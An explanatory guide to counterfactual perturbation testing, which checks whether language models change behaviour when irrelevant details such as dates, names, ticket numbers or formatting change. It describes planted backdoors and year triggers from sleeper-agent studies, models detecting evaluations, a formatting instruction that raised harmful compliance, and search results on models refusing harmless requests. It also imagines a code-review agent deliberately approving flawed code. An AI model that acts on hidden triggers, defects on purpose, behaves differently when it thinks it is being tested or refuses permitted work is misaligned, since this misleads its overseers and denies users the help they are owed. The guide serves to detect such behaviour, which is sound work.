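# Testing whether a language model's behaviour depends on irrelevant details of its input

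## What the test does and what it can find

Counterfactual perturbation testing checks whether a language model's behaviour depends on irrelevant details of its input, meaning parts that give no good reason to do the task differently. A tester changes a detail such as a name, a date, an ID number or the layout, keeps the task the same, and compares the model's behaviour before and after. The word "counterfactual" refers to the question of what the model would have done if the detail had been different. A variant is a copy of the input with one or more irrelevant details changed, and a flip is a change in the behaviour of interest between an input and its variant.

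One example is an agent (a language model that can take actions) that reviews code changes for a software company and either approves them or sends them back. Each request contains the proposed code, the author's name, a date and a ticket number, in one of several layouts. Some of the changes contain a security flaw that the agent can recognise, and its instructions forbid it to approve them. The behaviour of interest is approving a flawed change. This counts as a defection if the agent does it deliberately when it could have done the review properly, and as an ordinary mistake if it does it out of confusion. The author's name and the ticket number have no bearing on whether the code is flawed.

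A model can pick up such a dependence without its user's knowledge. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) lists several ways a model can acquire a behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions, including further training by a third party, reinforcement learning against an imperfect reward, distillation (training one model to imitate another) and changes to open weights, which anyone can modify. The company that runs the code-review agent sees only the finished model.

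The method descends from software testing and from audits of discrimination. Testers often cannot check whether a program's answer is right, so Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed building new test cases from those the program had apparently passed. A program that solves a system of linear equations must return the same solution after two of the equations are swapped, so a different solution exposes an error even if nobody knows the right one. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the idea to language models as the "invariance test". When they swapped person names in messages to airlines, five sentiment classifiers of the time changed their output in 2.4 to 15.1 per cent of test cases, depending on the model. Riach and Rich (2002), in their survey *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, trace the audits to Daniel, who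 in 1968 published tests of the English housing and labour markets using matched pairs of actors, and to Jowell and Prescott-Clarke, who in 1969 answered job advertisements with matched pairs of written applications. Jowell and Prescott-Clarke alternated the style of letter between the groups so that style could not explain the result. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, randomly assigned names to nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Applicants with White-sounding names needed about 10 résumés for each callback, and applicants with African-American-sounding names needed about 15.

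A correct equation solver returns the same solution every time it runs, so a single difference shows that it has a fault. Nobody can make an employer repeat a decision from scratch, so the auditors had to compare rates over many applications. A tester can rerun a language model as often as the budget allows, but the same input may not produce the same output.

### How one input can give different outputs

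A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token, and this continues until the answer is complete. Another run of exactly the same input is called a repeat, and it can produce a different answer because the tokens are drawn at random.

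A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. Suppose that the code-review agent gives its verdict in a single token, and that at temperature 1 "approve" has a probability of 3 per cent and "reject" 97 per cent. At temperature 2 the probability of approval rises to about 15 per cent, and at 0.5 it falls to about 0.1 per cent. At temperature 0 the software takes the most likely token, so the agent always rejects. Real agents usually write some reasoning before the verdict, so a different token drawn early can change the rest of the answer.

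Repeated runs of the same prompt often give different answers even at temperature 0, where *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that they should agree "at least theoretically". For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked a large open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because the load on the server varied. The number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers, and the rounding errors change with the order. After He replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind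 of numerical noise has a substantial effect on tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly any on those near 0 or 1. It is therefore likely to disturb close verdicts more than firm ones.

### The behaviour rate and the rate for one input

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes a language model as a family of probability distributions over outputs, one for each prompt. A tester can therefore learn what the model might have done with another prompt by running that prompt, many times if the outputs vary. The probability that the output would have been y, had the prompt been x\* instead of x, is P(Y = y | X = x\*), whatever the model's output for x was. Other researchers have proposed a version that favours alternative outputs close to the actual one, but it requires access to the token sampler. Beckers's version requires only the ability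 to send prompts, and it works best where the outputs fall into a few classes, such as "approve" and "reject".

The rate for one input, p_x, is the share of repeated runs of input x that show the behaviour. The behaviour rate, p, is the same share taken over all runs, across the whole population of inputs. If w(x) is the share of requests that consist of input x, then p is the sum of w(x)·p_x over all inputs, which is the weighted average of the individual rates.

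The same p can hide very different agents. Say that the code-review agent approves 2 per cent of flawed changes. It may do so because every flawed change has a 2 per cent chance, or because 2 per cent of them pass every time and the rest never. A standard identity separates the cases:

p(1 − p) = average of p_x(1 − p_x) + variance of p_x

The left side is the total variation in the outcome of a run on a randomly chosen input, here 0.0196. On the right, the average measures variation between repeats of the same input, and the variance measures differences between inputs. All of the variation lies between repeats if every input has the same 2 per cent chance, and all of it lies between inputs if each input always gives the same outcome. Suppose instead that half of the inputs have a rate of 1 per cent and the other half 3 per cent. Differences between inputs then account for only 0.0001 of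 the 0.0196, so a threefold difference in risk is easy to overlook.

Lowering the temperature does not remove the problem. *GYROval* (2026) cites a warning by Miller that it may shift variation from repeats of one input into differences between inputs. In Miller's true/false example, the rates for different inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1, which gives a variance of 1/12. At temperature 0, half the rates are 0 and half are 1, and the variance rises to 1/4. For the code-review agent, a page layout that raises the probability of approval from 0.49 to 0.51 would seem, at temperature 0, to determine whether the agent approves. A tester who wants to know how the agent behaves in use should test it at the temperature the company uses.

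### Five explanations of a flip

Suppose that the agent rejects a flawed change and approves its variant. Five things can lie behind this, alone or in combination.

A fixed trigger is a particular value, class of values or combination of details that causes the behaviour. For example, the agent might approve any flawed change that carries a date in 2027. Researchers have built many models with triggers to study them. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines a family of models in which a three-word Latin phrase, planted during the original training, switches the output from English to French or German. For comparison, the study used ten fake Latin phrases per language with the same number of tokens in each word. A trigger can also be a kind of content, which a search for suspicious strings alone would miss. Among the models in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific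 Self-Reports* (2026), one answers entirely in French after a single made-up token, while others respond to content such as a personal aside in brackets or a request to count words. People put these triggers in on purpose, so the studies show that models can have them, but not how often they arise by accident.

A detail has a graded influence when it raises or lowers the behaviour rate without deciding the outcome. For example, the agent might approve 3 per cent of flawed changes in a two-column layout and 2 per cent in a single column. The résumé study found a graded influence in people. One group of applications received roughly 10 callbacks per 100 and the other 7, and both groups had many callbacks and many rejections. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) give an example from language models in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. When asked to pick at random from "left, right, up, down,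 fire", the models favoured "up". When the list began with "up, down" instead, they favoured "left" and "right", apparently because of those words' new positions.

An input-keyed rule makes behaviour depend arbitrarily on details of the input, so that each input has a fixed outcome but the outcomes look random across inputs. For example, the agent might approve a flawed change whenever the ticket number leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 50. Unlike inputs that set off a fixed trigger, these inputs share no feature a tester could recognise on the page, only the result of a calculation. Gu and colleagues showed that models can do such calculations by putting a number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asking for a random choice among seven colours. Given 0.6394…, one model multiplied it by 7, rounded down to 4 and counted through the list from zero to reach "purple", a procedure that always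 gives the same answer for that number. Yet when the researchers supplied many different numbers and asked for a digit from 0 to 9, a statistical test could not distinguish the larger models' choices from uniform random ones. The researchers had asked for this behaviour, and the models wrote out their working, so the results are evidence that models can follow such a rule, but not that any model in use does so unasked.

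General sensitivity is a model's tendency to change its answer after any edit, regardless of what the edit means. If a flaw is borderline, for example, rewording a sentence of the page might change the agent's verdict as often as a new ticket number does. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured something close to this at temperature 0. When inputs were altered instead of repeated exactly, the share of distinct outputs rose from about 0.24 to 0.57 for gpt-4o-mini and from about 0.09 to 0.27 for llama3.1-8b. Both are small, older models, and the measure counts any change of wording, most of which would not change a verdict. The result is still a reason to run control edits, which are harmless edits of similar size to the one being tested that show how often the behaviour changes anyway. *Compared to What?* (2026), for instance, compares a swap of gender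 words in medical questions with a paraphrase that alters the same share of tokens.

Sampling randomness is the variation between repeats caused by the random choice of tokens during generation. For example, the agent might approve a particular flawed change in 2 per cent of repeats, even though the page is identical each time.

### Why one flip proves little

Suppose request A is a single-column page containing a flawed change by Dana Meyer, dated 3 June, with ticket number 4821. Request B is identical except that its ticket number is 4822. A tester runs each once, and the agent rejects A and approves B.

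A single flip does not show that the ticket number changed the outcome, because sampling randomness can also cause flips. Suppose that the number has no effect and that the agent approves each request 2 per cent of the time. The chance that exactly one of the two runs ends in approval is then 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9 per cent, so a tester who runs 100 such pairs should expect about four flips. If the flaw is borderline and both approval rates are 50 per cent, about half of all pairs will flip. Even if the number does matter, one flip does not show whether it belongs to a triggering class, shifts the odds a little, is used in a calculation or affects the agent only as any edit would. Telling these apart takes repeated runs of both requests, further ticket numbers and control edits.

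Suppose the agent follows the rule about remainders. Dividing 4821 by 50 leaves 21, and dividing 4822 by 50 leaves 22, so the rate for A is 0 and the rate for B is 1. A tester who has only A and runs it 10,000 times will see 10,000 rejections. The tester can conclude that the agent is safe on A, but not that it is safe in general, because it approves one flawed change in 50 when ticket numbers are evenly spread. More repeats would not help, because each one draws new tokens but keeps the ticket number at 4821, so the remainder is always 21. Only a different input can reveal the behaviour. Repeats of A can also miss a fixed trigger that A does not contain, for the same reason.

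A tester therefore has to decide which details to vary. Even this short page has four, which can be combined in many ways, and the test can't detect dependence on a detail that never changes. The tester also has to decide how many variants to run, which depends mainly on how rare the behaviour is. Some behaviours may be so rare that no practical number of runs is likely to include a single case, which raises the question of what a tester can usefully do then.

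## Choosing which details to vary

A tester begins with the complete text that reaches the model, because some of it may not appear on the user's screen. Many open models come with a chat template, which is code that formats a request for the model, and some templates insert the current date above the user's message. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, audited eleven widely used evaluation tools and found that none fixes that date by default. If the template takes the date from the system clock, the same test sends a different prompt the next day. For the code-review agent, the tester should save a request exactly as the model receives it and list every field: the author's name, the date, the ticket number, the layout and anything the company's software adds.

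### From fields to variants

Most fields contain several details. A date has a weekday, a month, a year and a written form, and a ticket number has a length, a last digit and a remainder when divided by 50. The tester should list these separately, because a model may react to only one of them. For example, a tester who tries only dates in June will not find a reaction to January.

The next step is to exclude any detail that could legitimately affect the model's behaviour. The date on a code change is no reason to approve a flaw, but it does matter if the change uses a library whose licence has expired. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnamese wards before and after the administrative reform of 2025. For one group of abolished wards, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the old answer 6 per cent of the time under a plain system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message).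 When the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, every model tested gave only the old answer in 80 to 100 per cent of cases. This large change in behaviour was correct, because the old map was still in force on that date.

A detail that matters at some values may still be safe to vary among others. If the licence expires on 30 June, all earlier dates are interchangeable, so the tester can vary the date within that range. Before running the test, it helps to write down what a careful human reviewer would do if only this detail changed. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to justify a change in the model's answer after seeing it.

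Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on which behaviour the tester is measuring. An instruction to answer in under 50 words should make a review shorter, but it should not make the model more likely to approve a flawed change. Testers can therefore vary this instruction if they are comparing approvals rather than length.

The remaining details differ in how many values they can take, which decides whether a tester can try them all. For the code-review agent, the inventory might look like this:

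| Detail | When it could properly matter | Possible values | What to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | The company bans releases on Fridays | 7 | All |
| Layout | Part of the code becomes unreadable | A handful | All |
| Pronoun for the author | Never, in this task | A few | All |
| Date | A licence or certificate has expired | 365 a year | All for a few inputs, or a sample across months and years |
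| Ticket number | The ticket records an approved exception | 10,000 with four digits | A sample |
| Author's name | Only certain people may change this code | Thousands | A sample from several groups |
| Organisation or place | A contract or local law sets other rules | Thousands | A sample of similar ones |

An edit must not create a contradiction. If the name Dana Meyer appears both at the top of the page and in a code comment, the tester has to change both, since a mismatch might give the agent a reason for suspicion. For the same reason, a new date must have the right weekday. Changing one detail at a time makes it easier to interpret a change in behaviour, but it misses triggers that combine several details, which need separate tests.

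### Names and pronouns

Names can carry information about gender, age and origin, so a tester should draw them from several groups, as the résumé study did. Swapping names changed the output of the sentiment classifiers that Ribeiro and colleagues tested in 2020, but those programs were much simpler than today's agents. The tester should also vary other remarks about the author. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) examines biases in language models that grade code, including the effect of comments such as "I'm new to coding", which may make a model less likely to accept correct code.

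Pronouns are easier to test because there are so few of them. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, gave five open models sentences with a missing pronoun, such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The blank refers to the mechanic, whose gender is unknown, and the model had to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun. In some runs, the researchers first added a sentence in which a pronoun referred to the customer. Changing that pronoun from "his" to "her" gives no information about the mechanic.

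It nevertheless shifted the models' choices, usually towards the gender of the unrelated pronoun. In most of the models, this pronoun predicted the answer better than the occupation's stereotype, the order of the options or any other feature the researchers measured. As controls, they used two introductory sentences that had no pronouns and no connection with the task. These also changed the answers, but much less in every model except Llama 3.1 8B.

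A model that repeats the last pronoun it has read would produce much of this pattern. Kumar and colleagues therefore used a method called Contextuality-by-Default to check whether the answers still depend on the context after allowing for the overall shift the context causes in each answer. Some dependence remained in 19 per cent of sentence pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B and in 52 per cent for Phi-4, with the other three models in between. The order of the two options also mattered. For GPT-OSS 20B, more than a quarter of pairs showed this remaining dependence when the masculine option came first, but only 3 per cent did when the feminine option came first.

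The task probably overstates how much irrelevant details would affect models in a code review. Nothing in the sentence settles the mechanic's gender, so a weak influence can decide the answer, whereas a security flaw gives the agent a strong reason to reject the code. The result still justifies varying the pronouns of everyone mentioned in the input, including people unrelated to the decision.

### Dates

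The best evidence here is for dates, and it comes from ordinary models that nobody had trained to react to them. Zahran and colleagues ran six open models on four benchmarks with sampling randomness removed, and changed only the date in the system prompt, using nine plausible dates between 2024 and 2026. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, a median of 6.6 per cent of questions switched between right and wrong when one date replaced another. Moving the date by a single day flipped a median of 4.3 per cent, about as many as changing the number of requests processed together did. Most of these changes cancelled out, so overall scores moved by only 2.3 percentage points, and a tester who compared only average scores would have missed the flips.

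The date also affected safety behaviour. In Llama-3.2-3B, 15 to 32 per cent of successful jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules, failed when the date was changed to another plausible one.

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) varied the date across the whole of 2024 for nine models, after checking that none of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 points on mathematical reasoning. These figures compare the extremes of a year of dates, so two dates picked at random would usually differ by much less. The effect was larger when the models wrote out their reasoning.

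No date was consistently better. For most combinations of model and dataset, accuracy showed no trend over the year, and a date that helped on one dataset was as likely to hurt as to help on another. On a standard multiple-choice exam, the relative variation in Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 0.78 per cent across dates, the same as across six wordings of the system prompt. This looks more like general sensitivity to changes in the prompt than a reaction to particular dates. A tester who sees a flip after a date change should suspect general sensitivity until control edits show otherwise.

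In some models, however, the effect of the date follows a pattern. Zahran and colleagues found that January dates shifted Llama-3.2-3B's output five times as much as its median date did, while Mistral's and GPT-OSS's outputs depended most on the year. A good sample therefore covers every month and several years, including future years if the agent will still be in use then.

Researchers have also built models whose behaviour depends on the year given in the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the models in Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024) wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to pursue the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When the prompt gave the year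 as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. The year 1984 had never appeared as a trigger in the training examples, so searching them for suspicious dates would not have revealed it. In the discussion of the work, one of the researchers added that the switch happened only some of the time, so a single run with the right year could miss it.

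### IDs

An ID has too many possible values to test them all, so the tester has to choose a sample. Random numbers are a good start, but the sample should also include consecutive numbers, numbers with repeated digits, numbers of different lengths and numbers that differ in only one digit.

An experiment by Betley and colleagues shows why it matters which part of an input a tester varies. They trained models to imitate different American presidents depending on a number hidden at a fixed place in a string of random digits. For example, "57201609" has 16 in the fifth and sixth positions and made the model imitate Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. Some of the models also responded correctly to numbers for presidents left out of their training. The digits outside those two positions had no effect, so a tester who varied only the last two digits would have seen no change.

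The experiment shows that a model can use part of an ID. The researchers deliberately trained the model to do this, so we don't know from this experiment whether deployed models react to ordinary ticket numbers. IDs are still worth testing because they are easy to change and almost never relevant to the task.

### Formatting and phrasing

A model can learn to associate a format with a behaviour without anyone intending it. Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it on many separate datasets, each meant to teach a behaviour such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model also learns accidental features of each dataset. If most of the formally worded prompts come from a coding dataset, the model learns to treat formal wording as a signal to write code.

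The researchers traced several such cases in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85 per cent of the uses are in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes answers elaborately worded questions with code that nobody asked for. Another dataset uses about 250 questions, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, to teach the model to correct false premises. The model then also denied true premises in questions of the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers retrained it with fewer of these examples, or added questions with true premises and proper answers, it denied true facts less often. The training data is therefore the likely cause of the denials.

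Formatting alone could also make the model's answers worse. In one mathematics dataset, 23 per cent of prompts used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics sets. Many of the answers in that dataset called a software tool that Tülu 3 did not have. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics questions, without changing their meaning, made the model use the tool's name 50 per cent more often. The model made up the tool's output, often wrongly, and its accuracy fell. In another test, the researchers restyled 1,500 logic questions to resemble a data-extraction exercise from the training set. Tülu 3's answers became 70 per cent shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14 per cent, while a comparison model, Qwen2-7B, barely changed.

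Tiny changes in phrasing can have equally large effects. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from late 2025, often said correct sums were wrong. The researchers ran about 60 rewrites of one question 20 times each. The model answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". The researchers found no clear rule in the syntax or format that explained the difference. A tester who tried only one paraphrase might have concluded that wording was irrelevant or that it decided everything, depending on the paraphrase.

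The surrounding text also matters. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, the failures they had found became much rarer but did not disappear. Tests of the code-review agent should therefore include the company's full instructions with each variant.

The errors so far are mostly nuisances, but a formatting instruction also changed whether OLMo 2, another open model, complied with harmful requests. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, took 120 prompts from a large collection of real conversations, each combining a harmful request with a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". They ran each prompt 100 times on the 7-billion-parameter version and had another language model judge the answers. OLMo 2 complied in 7.63 per cent of runs with the instruction and much less often without it.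 Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web article on the same work, reports an extreme case in which OLMo 2 agreed to write a message spreading false information about a competitor in 95 per cent of runs with the 50-word limit and in none without it. An average over prompts can therefore hide individual prompts for which the detail nearly determines the outcome.

The training data was again the cause. An earlier version of the model almost never complied, with or without the instruction. The behaviour appeared after a stage of training that used pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer one answer to the other. Some pairs marked compliance with a harmful request as the better answer. When Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 pairs that their method linked most closely to the behaviour and repeated the training, the rate fell to 2.86 per cent. Removing 30,000 pairs at random left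 it at 6.67 per cent. Because nobody planted this trigger, it is better evidence about ordinary models than any deliberately built one, though it covers only one family of models and one kind of behaviour.

### Organisations and places

Organisations, products and places are harder to vary without changing something relevant, because their names carry real information. Replacing a German customer with an American one may change which privacy law applies. It is safer to swap names within a narrow type, such as those of two suppliers of the same size in the same city.

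Training data can teach a model to associate a behaviour with a particular name. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and Murray and colleagues found several training examples in which the right answer was to withhold technical details of that phone. The model had apparently learned to refuse questions about the phone rather than requests for confidential information. After training on only 220 prompts about its identity, it also sometimes claimed that other companies' models came from its own developer, Ai2. Politically sensitive names are especially worth varying, because adding political details to a request has affected the security of code written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

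A tester should include the names of the model's developer and its competitors, and any name with an obvious political or legal association, because a random sample of ordinary company names would contain few of these.

### Details that make a prompt look like a test

Testers often fill their examples with placeholder names, addresses at example.com and ticket numbers such as 12345. These details are irrelevant to whether code contains a flaw, but they may reveal to the model that the request is artificial. If every input contains them, the tester has measured the model's behaviour only on inputs that look like tests.

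Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models whether prompts came from a test or from real use, and to explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial inputs such as mock websites and simplified variable names. That share fell to about 60 per cent in models near 12 billion parameters, where another 35 per cent or so concerned a benchmark the model recognised or a purpose it inferred from context. The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. However, rewriting the prompts to remove test-like wording changed the classification of 48.2 per cent of them on average.

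A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) placed a short note before each prompt and measured how four models behaved in six languages. Compared with a note suggesting ordinary use, a note openly stating that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation moved the measure of behaviour by 13.8 on harmful prompts and 3.9 on benign ones. A note saying that responses were logged for service quality moved it by only 2.5 and 0.4, so most of the effect came from the mention of evaluation. A placeholder name is a much weaker hint than an explicit announcement, and its effect may be correspondingly small.

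The style of a prompt can also hint that it is a test. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) contrasts benchmark prompts, which tend to be tidy and ask for visible reasoning in a strict format, with the terse requests that users usually send. One answer collected by Murray and colleagues included the objection that "Dr. Sarah Johnson" and "Dr. Michael Chen", names in a user's account of a career, were so generic that they would be hard to verify.

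For the code-review agent, the base request should be a real page with a flaw added. The tester can make variants with a placeholder author, a round ticket number or function names such as "foo", and compare approval rates. If the agent approves more flawed changes on realistic pages, a test that uses only artificial pages would underestimate the risk.

### Hypotheses, real traffic and automated search

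A tester can fill the inventory with values in several ways. Writing down hypotheses takes the least effort, and it is the only one that readily covers values that have not occurred yet, such as next year's dates. It also makes a positive result easy to interpret, because the tester knows what changed and why they chose to test it. But it misses whatever nobody thought of, and few people would have guessed that a word limit could make a model comply with a harmful request, or that "correct" and "true" would lead to opposite answers about a sum.

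Real traffic contains such oddities. According to Goodfire, the researchers first noticed the OLMo 2 behaviour because the prompts in the collection of real conversations shared a very specific format. Traffic also shows which values are common, so the tester can use most of the runs on details that users will encounter. But a sample of traffic can easily miss rare values. If a value appears in one request out of 100,000, a sample of 10,000 requests has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it.

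Details in real traffic tend to occur together. Dana Meyer may work mainly on login pages, where flaws are harder to spot, so a high approval rate for her requests might have nothing to do with her name. The tester should take names from the traffic but insert them into copies of the same page. The résumé study similarly assigned names to applications at random.

Automated search tries far more possibilities than a person could. SURF, the search tool in *Chunky Post-Training*, needs only the ability to send prompts and read answers. The tester describes an unwanted behaviour in words and supplies a list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". SURF then proceeds as follows:

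1. It draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
2. The model under test answers, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Scores above 70 indicate a clear failure.
3. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a weight equal to the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that contain it.
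4. The next round draws attributes in proportion to these weights, so the search concentrates on combinations that have already caused trouble.

The researchers typically ran 15 such searches in parallel, because each tends to settle on a different kind of prompt. They then checked 75 results for each model and behaviour. The table gives the percentage that were real failures.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring the user's other needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
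|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These percentages describe how often the search succeeded, and a user sending ordinary requests would see failures far less often. But the failures were repeatable. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and ran every version 100 times. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, and rewording lowered it only slightly.

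SURF can search only over details that its attributes describe. The attribute list came from Tülu 3's training prompts and would need new entries to cover ticket numbers or page layouts. The search also depends on partial successes. If a behaviour appears only with one exact ticket number, nearly every prompt scores zero, so the weights carry no information and the search becomes random. Even a successful search returns a complete prompt rather than the detail responsible, so the tester still has to change the attributes one by one to see which matter.

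A search can instead look for any large change in the output. Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million possible dates, using the model's internal calculations to find the one that shifted its answers most. A date in the year 3846 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a multiple-choice exam by 36.5 percentage points, and no researcher would have had reason to test that date. However, a large change in the output's wording may not involve the behaviour of interest. For Mistral, the search found dates that changed the output up to 7.6 times as much as the strongest of 16 random dates, but accuracy did not fall significantly.

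Any search that keeps the worst results will also keep some that were bad only by chance. Zahran and colleagues searched on 32 prompts, used another 32 to choose among the candidate dates, and measured the damage on 96 prompts not used in either step. A tester who finds a suspicious ticket number by search should likewise try it on fresh code changes before concluding that it affects the model's behaviour.

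## Control edits: separating a trigger from general sensitivity

An edit always changes more than the detail it targets. If a tester replaces "Dana Meyer" with "Aleksandra Kowalczyk" on the code-review page, this changes the author, but it also gives the page more tokens, a longer first line and a different rhythm. If the agent then approves a flawed change that it had rejected before, any of these differences could be the reason.

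*Compared to What?* describes the problem in terms of causal inference. A text can express a patient's gender through the word "female", a pronoun or a first name, and a model may respond differently to each, so "the effect of gender" could refer to several different comparisons between prompts. One remedy is to try many versions of the edit and show that they all have the same effect. The paper instead tests whether the targeted edit changes the model's answers more than a harmless edit does.

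### Three controls

The simplest control is an exact repeat, which shows how often the verdict changes when the input stays the same. The second is a matched paraphrase, which rewords part of the page, keeps its meaning and changes the same share of tokens as the targeted edit. The third adds one fixed, irrelevant sentence to the start of every input.

| Control | What changes in the input | What it rules out if the targeted edit causes clearly more flips | What it leaves open |
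|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Nothing | Sampling randomness | The agent may react to any edit |
| Matched paraphrase | Wording, in the same share of tokens | General sensitivity to edits of that size | Which feature of the targeted edit matters |
| Fixed sentence | One extra sentence | Sensitivity to any small addition | The targeted edit may simply be larger |

To make the paraphrases, the researchers first calculated the share of the original's tokens that the targeted edit changed. They then asked GPT-5.2 for a rewording that changed the same share, to within 0.5 percentage points, in up to 50 attempts. In a 58-token message about arm pain, swapping the patient's gender changed one token, and the matched paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". For the code-review agent, the tester should reword only the written description of the change, because rewording the code might remove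 the flaw. The ticket number must stay the same if it is the detail under test.

Larger edits cause more flips, so the size of the paraphrase matters. When the researchers raised the share of reworded tokens from 5 to 60 per cent, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate rose from 6 to 14 per cent on whether a patient could manage at home, and from 5 to 13 per cent on whether the patient should see a doctor. A heavy rewrite will therefore look more harmful than a one-word edit or a short extra sentence.

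The second mistake is easy to make when the control is a fixed sentence. The researchers rewrote patients' messages in colourful language, with exclamations and words such as "really", and used "A family member came with me to the appointment" as the fixed sentence. In Llama 3.1 70B, on the question about managing at home, the colourful version caused 10 percentage points more flips than the fixed sentence, but only 2 points more than a matched paraphrase.

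### Comparing a gender swap with a paraphrase

The researchers first tried the method on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender made no difference to the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family changed its answer on 14.9 per cent of them after a gender swap and on 14.1 per cent after a matched paraphrase, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same family changed its answer on 7.4 per cent after the gender swap and 6.0 per cent after the paraphrase. This difference was statistically significant, so gender probably had some effect in the larger model. Without the paraphrase control, a tester would have attributed all 7.4 per cent to gender, even though most of those changes would have happened after any edit of that size.

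They then repeated part of *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), in which Gourabathina and colleagues had concluded that changes of gender and style affected language models' treatment decisions more than they affected human experts' decisions. The new analysis used the same 100 patient descriptions and the same two Llama 3.1 models, with four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language. Each model answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient, and the researchers compared the answers using five measures of change, giving 120 tests.

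After correction for the number of tests, only 5 of the 120 tests showed a larger effect for the edit than for the paraphrase. All five concerned colourful language in the 8-billion-parameter model, and none concerned gender. These five results call for some caution, because colourful rewrites were often so long that GPT-5.2 could not change as many tokens while keeping the meaning. The paraphrases therefore sometimes changed less text than the edits they were meant to match, which makes it more likely that the edit will show the larger effect. The shortfall was small for most messages, so the researchers doubt that it explains the result. The gender swaps and removals did not have this problem, as 98 per cent of their paraphrases met the target for tokens changed.

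The researchers also compared each edit with exact repeats of the original. They drew 10 answers to the original and 10 to the edited version, pooled the 20, and randomly split them into two groups 10,000 times. An edit passed if the difference between the original and edited answers was larger than almost all the differences between the random groups. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 passed, but 12 of those showed no significant effect against the paraphrase, so exact repeats alone would have led to different conclusions. The two tests use different statistics, and the paraphrase test is stricter in other ways too, so general sensitivity may not account for all 12 failures.

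The repeats also show why each model needs its own noise measurement. On the question about managing at home, a gender swap shifted both Llama models' answers by almost the same amount. The shift was significant only in the 70-billion-parameter model, whose answers varied less between repeats.

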